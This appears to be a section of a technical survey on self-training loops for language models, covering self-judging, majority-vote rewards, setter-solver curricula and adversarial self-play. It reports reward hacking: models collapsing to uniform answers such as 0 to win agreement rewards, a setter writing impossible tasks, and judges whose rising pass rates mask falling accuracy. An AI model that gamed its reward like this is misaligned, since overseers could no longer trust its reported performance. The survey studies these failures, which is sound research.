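Checking a completed Sudoku is in principle much easier than solving one, but only the largest model could make use of the difference. Filtering almost tripled the accuracy of its Sudoku answers. On trivia, even that model gained almost nothing, perhaps because recognising the answer requires the same fact as producing it.

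Newer measurements complicate the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap because recall faded faster than recognition. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so a model's judgments can be out of date even when its answers are current.

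Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it could judge its own answers equally well, then out of 100 answers it would keep 40 of the 50 correct ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the answers it kept would be correct.

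That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the altered scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is likely to be one it finds plausible. This may be why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. Extra reasoning did not close the gap in the commercial models. Smaller models distilled from larger ones had wider gaps even though they were worse at checking, so a wide gap can reflect poor recall as well as good judgment.

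Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop for several rounds on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion weights. Training made the models more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce any correct answer in a large batch of attempts at the same question. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training removed them.

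### Errors the judge cannot see

A self-grading loop can improve a model quickly and then stall. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 5% contain errors the judge cannot detect, and 75% contain errors it can. The judge passes 90% of both the correct answers and those with undetectable errors, and 10% of those with detectable errors. Each new model reproduces the mix of answers that passed.

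In the first round, the judge passes 30 of every 100 answers the model writes. Of these, 18 (60%) are correct, 4.5 have hidden errors, and 7.5 have visible errors.

| Round | Correct | Hidden errors | Visible errors | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 89.7% |

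Accuracy then stays at 80%, because correct answers and hidden errors pass at the same rate, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 17 and then to 2.5, much as it did in the experiments. Meanwhile, hidden errors rise from 5% to 20% of all answers.

A slight preference for hidden errors is much worse. A judge might prefer them if wrong answers are neater or more confident than right ones. If it passes hidden errors 95% of the time, accuracy peaks at 77% in round 3 and then falls. Hidden errors outnumber correct answers by round 26, and by round 52 the model is less accurate than it was at the start. The judge's pass rate rises throughout, from 91% in round 3 to 92.5% in round 26, so anyone relying on it would think the model was still improving.

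### One model as writer and judge

The best-known early version of this loop appeared in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions. They added 1,630 examples of judging answers, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

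A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It then scored each answer out of five three times, awarding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and averaged the scores to reduce noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and training raised the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other. The newly trained model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

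| Measure | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The judge improved even though these rounds included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging. However, most of the judge's improvement came from the human-ranked examples, which had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

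Other results suggest the model was getting better at presenting what it already knew. It improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 60.27% to 57.70% over the two rounds. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to score longer answers higher. GPT-4, which decided the wins in the table, may have shared that bias. But the researchers themselves preferred the later models in a small blind test, which suggests that length did not explain all of the gains.

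*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tried to fix the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning. It also describes another variant, in which the model evaluates its own judgments.

### Majority vote as the grade

A simpler approach replaces the judge with the self-consistency reward, which depends only on a majority vote among the model's own answers. *TTRL* (2025) used this reward to train models on test questions without giving them the correct answers.

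Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two ways in which such a vote can fail. A small sample may miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, they write the chance of a wrong vote as

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the sampled vote differs from the most likely answer. As the number of samples grows, V approaches zero and U approaches B.

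If a model is right in 60% of its attempts at a question, a majority vote of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time, and much larger votes are almost always right. If it is right in only 40%, a vote of 11 is right 25% of the time and a vote of 101 only about 2%, so adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generally cannot identify the questions it usually gets wrong without outside help, because a confident majority looks the same whether or not it is right.

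*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when small models answered hard science questions, a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of the questions. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which questions were safe to vote on.

Even so, the method can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on majority votes over 32 answers per problem. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about twice that of the original model. With two of the sets, the peak was about the same as for a model trained on the true answers.

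On the third set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because the answers always agree. The same thing happened on one of the other sets when training ran longer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight model trained on science questions. On one question, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but training had taught it to discard its solutions and answer 0.

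Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Researchers have also tried less drastic remedies, such as rewarding agreement across related versions of a question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

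### A trained judge for proofs

Voting doesn't work well for proofs, because two correct proofs may have little in common and a correct conclusion can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs. They call it a verifier, but this report calls it a judge because it is a language model.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor faults, or 0 for a failure. The judge learned to list the faults in a proof and then predict its score, and it received more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

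The judge could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. Mathematicians again provided the initial examples. Adding this check to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than independent ratings would have been.

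The team then trained a proof writer against the judge. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the writer tended to declare it correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of the self-assessment

A failed proof earns a reward of 0 if the model that wrote it rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its faults. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model rates it perfect. This gives the model an incentive to look for mistakes and fix them before it finishes.

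As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the judge needed new training examples. For each new proof, the team generated many independent analyses and used further model calls to check the reported faults. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with those of experts.

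The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. The proofs required a great deal of computation. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

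### Judging whole research projects

Research tasks are harder to judge than proofs, because they may have no correct answer and can take hours. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tests MASS, a loop for such tasks in which one model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges it and improves how the work is organised.

The model begins with a written plan for a team of its own copies. The plan specifies each copy's role, what it must report and the order in which the copies work. After the team attempts a task, the model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan, which is the only thing this part of the loop changes.

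The second part changes the weights. The model runs the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs. It then trains on the records of the top 15 runs, with the plan removed, so that it learns to organise the work without being given a plan. The first cycle used 119 records from just eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

Lee and colleagues report that after two cycles, the model achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times its original performance per output token on four research benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the model does better work or because it writes less, so the scores themselves also matter. The table includes two coding benchmarks, on which the model did slightly worse.

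| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (working scientific programs) | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research reports, share of requirements met) | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling, where 1 is the best human result) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.2% |
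| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The DSBench score rose by only 2%, so most of the efficiency gain there must have come from shorter output. On MLR-Bench, where an unfinished paper scores zero, the higher overall score came with more finished papers rather than better ones. The number of finished papers rose from 31 to 50 out of 60, while their average score fell from 3.07 to 2.88. Those averages cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that quality fell.

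The judge seemed to improve much more. Its agreement with two stronger outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. The training records contained only work on tasks, with no examples written to teach judging. The loop did not use the outside models' verdicts, which served only to measure the results.

Another test suggests that the first cycle mainly taught the model to use skills it already had. Given only the task, the trained model beat the original in 62.4% of comparisons. When Lee and colleagues told both models to organise a team, its win rate fell to 53.5%.

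### Whether a better judge can correct shared errors

The main objection to these loops, which Lee and colleagues raise themselves, is that the same learned assumptions shape a model's answers and its judgments, so its feedback may reinforce mistakes it should correct. A model that has learned a false theorem will use it in a proof and then approve the proof.

The reply is that the judge can improve too, and even a modest improvement could raise accuracy again. In the example above, accuracy stopped at 80% because the judge passed correct answers and hidden errors equally often. If a later judge passed only 80% of hidden errors and still passed 90% of correct answers, ten more rounds would raise accuracy to 93%.

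But the improvement has to affect the hidden errors, and the published figures for judges don't show whether it does. The judge in the example starts with 86% of its verdicts correct. If it learns to reject 98% of visible errors instead of 90%, its share of correct verdicts rises to 92%, but accuracy still stops at 80%. The rise from 73% to 93% in MASS is an average over all comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the judge learned to detect errors it previously missed or only got better at rejecting visible ones.

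A judge can learn to reliably detect errors that it at first detects only occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw in each analysis, and the analyses are independent, it will detect the flaw at least once in 64 analyses 99.9% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can teach the judge to find such flaws in a single attempt. This is how DeepSeek's judge kept improving after people stopped labelling proofs. The method fails for errors that the judge never detects, and it works less well when the analyses tend to miss the same errors.

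For errors of that kind, the judge needs information that the model doesn't have. This can come from another model that makes different mistakes. *Co-RL* (2026) trains several models together and rewards each for agreeing with another's answers. This did better than earlier self-rewarding methods and in many settings matched or beat training on the true answers. The paper also shows theoretically that this method can correct errors that a model rewarding itself would reinforce. But if all the models share an error, their agreement cannot reveal it.

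People are another source, and they helped train the judges used by both Yuan and colleagues and Shao and colleagues. MASS used no human judgments to choose its training records, and its gains on public benchmarks were modest. These projects differ too much to compare directly, but a wider survey found a similar pattern. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) examined 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was stronger when the check behind it was more reliable. The checks ranged from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, to a model's unaided opinion of itself, the least.

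## Letting a model set the problems it solves

Most self-grading loops get their questions from people or from a separate, fixed model. A fixed supply of questions becomes too easy as the solver improves. A model could instead write its own questions and adjust their difficulty as it learns. Researchers have built many loops of this kind since 2025, which differ mainly in how they reward the problem setter and where they get the reference answer.

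### One round of the loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on small Python programs that the models wrote themselves.

1. The setter writes a task. It receives some tasks from earlier rounds, with an instruction to write something different, and returns a program and an input. Suppose the program adds up the digits in a piece of text, and the input is "a1b22".
2. Python runs the program to get the reference answer, which is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
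3. The solver receives the program and the input, but not the output, and makes several attempts to predict it. Suppose that three of eight attempts give 5, and the other five give 23 because they treat "22" as a single number.
4. The system computes the pass rate, here 3/8 or 37.5%.
5. Correct attempts earn the solver a reward. The setter earns one minus the pass rate, here 0.625.
6. The training algorithm changes the weights to make the better-rewarded attempts and tasks more probable.

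The next round starts with a slightly different solver. If it now gets digit sums right most of the time, similar tasks earn the setter less reward, so training moves the setter towards harder tasks.

Two more kinds of task use the same ingredients. In one, the solver receives a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output. In the other, the solver receives a short description with several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python then tests the program on examples the solver was not given. Zhao and colleagues started the loop from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

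### Why a task needs both successes and failures

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares attempts at the same task with each other. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the digit example, if a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77.

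If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on the weights.

Absolute Zero instead compares an attempt's reward with the average reward for all tasks of the same type. Attempts at a task the solver always solves can still have a positive advantage, but the advantage is the same for every attempt, so training cannot favour attempts with better reasoning.

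*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best pass rate is one half. It relies on a result that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p) / 2β², where p is the pass rate and β is a constant. This minimum is largest when p is one half. The argument supports tasks of medium difficulty, but it doesn't prove that one half is ideal, because the actual distance could be larger at some other pass rate.

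### How the setter earns its reward

The setter's reward in Absolute Zero is 1 − p, or zero if p is 0 or 1. R-Zero instead uses

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

which is largest when p is one half. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, describe a third system, PasoDoble, whose difficulty reward is 1.1 − p. It pays nothing if p is 20% or less, because such a low pass rate may mean that the reference answer is wrong. The table applies the three formulas to eight attempts and leaves out the separate rewards and penalties that R-Zero and PasoDoble use to encourage variety.

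| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | PasoDoble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Absolute Zero seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves, but a setter that aims for one success in eight will often get none. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the setter's average reward over eight attempts is

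1 − q − (1 − q)⁸

This is largest when q is about 26%, where the setter earns 0.65 on average. A task with a true chance of one in eight earns only 0.53, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time, and a task with a chance of one half earns 0.50. So the two formulas differ less in practice than the table suggests. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the most rewarding tasks would be those the solver gets right only about 6% of the time.

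The definition of p matters more. In Absolute Zero, p is the share of attempts that match Python's output. In R-Zero, it is the share that match the solver's most common answer. In the digit example, R-Zero would use 23 as the reference answer, so p would be 62.5%. The setter would receive a reward of 0.75, more than in Absolute Zero for the same task, and training would push the solver towards the wrong answer.

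Later papers have criticised R-Zero's reward on other grounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which aims to teach a model to use tools, objects that the reward measures only how uncertain the solver is. A solver can be uncertain about a question that doesn't require a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several different solvers disagree.

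### Four systems and their results

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth system, Language Self-Play, in which the model writes instructions for itself to follow. Many of these instructions have no single correct response. The four systems differ in where answers come from and whether the roles share weights.

| System | Weights | Source of the reference answer | Models |
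|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 3 to 14 billion | Python runs the program | One in both roles |
| R-Zero | 3 to 8 billion | Majority vote among the solver's answers | Two, from the same starting model |
| PasoDoble | 0.5 to 4 billion | The setter, using a passage of mathematical text | Two, from the same starting model |
| Language Self-Play | 3 billion | None (a reward model scores the response) | One in both roles |

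In *Absolute Zero*, the loop raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 selected mathematics problems, scored 48.6%. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-weight version to 13.2 for the 14-billion-weight version. Most of the 7-billion-weight model's improvement was in mathematics, where it rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though it had practised only on code.

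A general-purpose model of the same size improved from 39.8% to 46.8%. This is a large gain, but the instruction-tuned version its developers had already released scored 46.7%. The loop therefore about matched ordinary fine-tuning, without the human examples.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the setter's training contributed. When they trained only the solver, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4%, so 5.6 of the 7 points did not depend on training the setter. Variety seems to have mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8% when the setter received the same prompt each time, without examples of past tasks.

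Each round of R-Zero first trains the setter, then freezes it while it writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times and trains on the questions where three to seven answers match the most common one. According to *R-Zero*'s project page, a 4-billion-weight model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.58% to 48.06% in the first round, then more slowly to 48.44% and 49.07% in the next two.

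Training the setter helped more here than in Absolute Zero. The same model reached 44.36% with questions from an untrained setter, so the setter's training accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points gained in the first round. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it accounts for 1.5 of 4.2 points.

The setter learned to write harder questions. Huang and colleagues tested the first-round solver on questions from all three rounds, grading it against answers from GPT-4o. It scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, similarly reports that the solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives.

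Harder questions also made the majority vote, which supplied the reference answers, less reliable. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the vote was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In longer runs, the solver's performance eventually fell.

Huang and colleagues also ran R-Zero with one model in both roles. The table compares this version with the usual two-model version, using a different sample of questions.

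| Round | Mathematics score, two models | Votes correct, two models | Mathematics score, one model | Votes correct, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06% | 71.0% | 47.31% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44% | 56.2% | 46.95% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12% | 48.8% | 45.57% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52% | 42.2% | 43.89% | 33.8% |

The single model did worse in every round and declined after the first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Sharing weights did no clear harm in the discriminator systems SGALM and RARO, probably because they had real examples or expert answers to learn from, whereas R-Zero takes both its questions and its answers from the models in the loop. Absolute Zero also uses one model, but Python provides its answers. Zhao and colleagues did not test a two-model version, so this explanation remains a guess.

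**PasoDoble.** The setter in PasoDoble writes both the question and the reference answer. Because the setter and solver are copies of the same model and about equally able, the setter cannot be relied on to answer questions that the solver finds hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the setter a passage of mathematical text that the solver does not see. The 20% threshold removes many questions with wrong reference answers, but not those where the solver often makes the same mistake as the setter.

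In a post about the project, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that a 1.7-billion-parameter solver improved from 45% to 67% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The 45% was measured after a short round of supervised fine-tuning that taught the model the answer format but made it slightly worse. The original model scored 48.7% with four worked examples in its prompt. The gain over that score is still large, at about 18 points rather than 22.

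Results depended strongly on model size. The average score of a model with 4 billion weights on six mathematics tests rose from 35.3% to 51.2%, although format training alone had brought it to 41.5%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, improved only from 11.7% to 12.1%, and it got worse in a version that trained the two roles in alternating blocks. The training relied on a large collection of mathematical writing as well as the examples used for format training, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as unsupervised.

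In the first version of Language Self-Play, a reward model scores each response. The solver is trained to raise this score, and the setter's reward is the negative of the solver's average. Any instruction that leads to bad responses therefore raises the setter's reward, even if it is impossible to follow. One instruction after 500 training steps was a sensible question about Montessori classrooms, but one after 1,000 steps was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

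In some runs the contest degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that was helpful. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by adding a second score, out of seven, that a frozen copy of the original model gives for the clarity of the instruction and the usefulness of the response. Both roles receive this score, so the setter benefits from writing clear instructions that the solver can answer well. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

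Kuba and colleagues compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model compared with itself would win about a third of the time and otherwise tie or lose. The model trained with the strict contest won 40.1% of its comparisons, the one trained with the quality score won 40.6%, and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions, won 40.9%. Further training of the Alpaca-trained model raised its win rate to 43.1% with the quality-score version and lowered it to 40.0% with the strict contest.

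### Open-ended writing and whole environments

Reward models and judges have their own biases, so Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without either. In G-Zero, which they published in May 2026, the setter writes a request together with a short hint for answering it. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the hint is added to the prompt:

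δ = the average, over the answer's tokens, of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.45, δ is about 0.105. A redundant or irrelevant hint barely changes the probability, so δ is near zero. The setter's reward is δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver then answers again with the hint and is trained to prefer the hinted answer to its first one, even when the hint is absent. For this step, Huang and colleagues keep only the half of the examples with the lowest δ, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer.

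A large δ shows that the hint changed the answer, but the new answer may be worse. For example, a hint to reply in another language would produce a very high δ. Discarding the top half would probably remove this extreme case, but not a hint that is subtly wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes close to the best possible solver if hinted answers are nearly always better. Without a judge or a verifier, nothing in the loop checks this condition.

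G-Zero's gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures of conversation, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for one 8-billion-weight model and from 42.77% to 43.90% for another. On AlpacaEval, the measure closest to G-Zero's purpose, the second model improved from 24.12% to 27.86%, but the first fell from 8.94% to 8.47%. R-Zero lowered the overall average of both models, mainly because they became worse at following instructions, so G-Zero's main advantage may be that it does less damage to other skills.

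*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) extends the setter's job to writing whole training environments as Python programs. An environment presents a situation, responds to each of the solver's actions and awards a score. A simple one might pick a secret five-letter word, report which letters of each guess are right, and award a point if the solver finds the word within six tries. The same model, with 4, 8 or 30 billion weights, acts as both setter and solver.

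The setter again writes a hint, but SPADE measures its effect on the solver's score. In one environment, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. There is no gap in a trivial environment, where the solver succeeds either way, or in an impossible one, where the hint doesn't help. Unlike a pass rate of zero, the gap can also identify a task that the solver always fails alone but could learn to do. The gap makes up 40% of the setter's reward. The other 60% depends on the win rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%.

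Because the environment runs as code, the score follows the program's rules, but the setter also wrote those rules, and a mistake in them could reward the wrong behaviour. The system checks that each program runs. For environments involving software tools, it also uses a language model to check that the goals are achievable.

Liu and colleagues trained comparison models on a fixed set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The table gives the average score across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

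| Model size | Original | Hand-built environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 38.9% | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 8 billion weights | 49.8% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| 30 billion weights | 50.2% | 53.0% | 58.3% |

The advantage over the hand-built set was clearest in the largest model, which has 30 billion weights. About four-fifths of that model's gain over its original version came from four categories of procedurally generated puzzles, which resemble the games it trained on. Its scores on two competition mathematics tests rose by only about one point each. In a separate experiment with tool-use environments, the same model improved from 62.0% to 75.9% on a test of multi-step tool use, which also closely resembles its training.

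SPADE, like PasoDoble, depends on outside text. The setter in the games experiment draws on 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Its environments scored 0.68 for diversity with these documents and 0.04 without them, on a scale where 1 means that all the environments are different.

### Whether this is really self-play

These loops differ from self-play in Go, where the two sides play the same game and one side's gain is the other's loss. In Absolute Zero, the training objective adds the setter's reward to the solver's, and the setter gets no reward if the solver always fails. The setter is therefore arguably more like a teacher who chooses exercises than like an opponent, and "automatic curriculum" would arguably be a better name than "self-play".

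Researchers describe the relationship between setter and solver in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call PasoDoble partially zero-sum. *CPMöbius* presents the two roles as a collaborating coach and player, while *Search Self-Play* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of competition and cooperation. *SAGE* is closer to a real contest, since its setter earns a positive reward only if it solves its own problem and the solver fails. The broad use of "self-play" also predates language models. In 2017, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used "asymmetric self-play" for a system in which one agent sets tasks for another.

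The name "self-play" matters mainly because it suggests that training leads toward a strategy no opponent can exploit. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has this property, so a program becomes harder for anyone to beat as it gets closer to equilibrium. The rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't guarantee similar progress. For example, a setter could write only multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. This could keep the pass rate at one half and earn R-Zero's full difficulty reward indefinitely, while the solver learned only to multiply longer numbers.

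The objection is weaker for SPADE. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, at any equilibrium of a certain kind the solver plays every valid environment as well as possible without hints. This is a meaningful end point, but the proof doesn't show that training reaches it. The proof also covers only the hint gap, whereas most of the setter's actual reward comes from the target win rate.

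Making the game strictly competitive would not solve the problem either. Language Self-Play began with a zero-sum game, and the setter gained by writing impossible instructions. The method worked better once both roles were also rewarded for quality, although the game was then no longer zero-sum. A setter can make the game impossible because it writes the tasks, whereas a Go player has to follow fixed rules.

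If we call these systems curricula, it is more useful to test whether the learned setter does better than a good supply of ordinary problems. SPADE beat hand-built environments by 1.6 to 5.3 points, and training the setter in Absolute Zero added 1.4 points over leaving it untrained. The benefit may not be steady. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* examined the three kinds of coding task that Absolute Zero uses and found that the amount a model could learn from its own tasks varied substantially from round to round.

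## Contests between copies of one model

Two copies of a language model can also play each other at a strictly competitive (zero-sum) game with fixed rules. As in Go and chess, the rules decide the winner, so training needs no judge, and the opponent improves along with the model. AlphaZero was trained only to win, but researchers who train language models on games usually hope the models will learn reasoning habits they can use elsewhere.

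### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, using a word game called Adversarial Taboo. One copy of a model, the attacker, is given a secret word and tries to get the other copy, the defender, to say it unwittingly. The attacker may not say the word itself. The defender wins by announcing the right word, and loses by announcing a wrong one or saying the secret word unwittingly. If neither copy wins within five turns, the game is a draw. A program can determine the result by searching the conversation for the word.

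The models could not follow the rules reliably at first, so the team trained them to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. The models then went through three rounds of self-play, with secret words from a list of the 50,000 most common in English. They trained only on the winning side's moves, mixed with ordinary instruction data to preserve their other abilities. The table gives an average over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

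| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the most useful baseline because the self-play rounds included the same instruction data. Compared with that baseline, three rounds of self-play added 1.38 points for LLaMA and 0.95 for Baichuan, about two-fifths of each model's total gain. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.00 to 57.75 even though its average rose. Self-play at two non-adversarial games, 20 Questions and a city-guessing game, left LLaMA slightly worse than the original model.

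### How self-play can go in circles

A model that always beats its previous version may not be improving overall. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors and always chooses rock. Training against that version produces a model that plays paper, training against paper produces one that plays scissors, and training against scissors produces one that plays rock, so after three rounds the model is back to its original strategy.

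Training against a pool of past versions keeps a model from learning only to beat its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model meets a randomly chosen past version in each game, and the pool holds one rock player and one paper player. Scissors only breaks even, since it beats paper and loses to rock, while paper comes out ahead because it beats rock and ties with paper. If training continues this way for long enough, the three moves approach equal shares of the pool, and no opponent can exploit a player that picks its moves in those proportions.

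Most games that people enjoy reward skill, unlike rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes these "games of skill" as having layers. Any strategy in a higher layer beats any strategy in a lower one, while strategies within a layer can beat each other in cycles. Suppose a game has many layers, each with three styles of play that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors. A beginner who plays the rock style loses to any second-layer player, but also to a beginner who plays the paper style. If training makes only the smallest change needed to beat the current player, it can cycle through the three beginner styles forever. Once the pool of opponents contains all three, no beginner can beat every member, so a new player that does must be in the second layer or above.

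Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version of this for a pool of fixed size in which each new player beats every current member and replaces one of them. Progress is certain if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. A smaller pool is enough if some member is already above that layer, because the layers narrow towards the top. There are many ways to play moderately well but few ways to play perfectly or lose to everyone, which gives the game the shape of a spinning top. A model that starts out strong, for instance because it has learned from human data, therefore needs less variety in its opponents. In a game with no cycles, the latest copy is a sufficient opponent.

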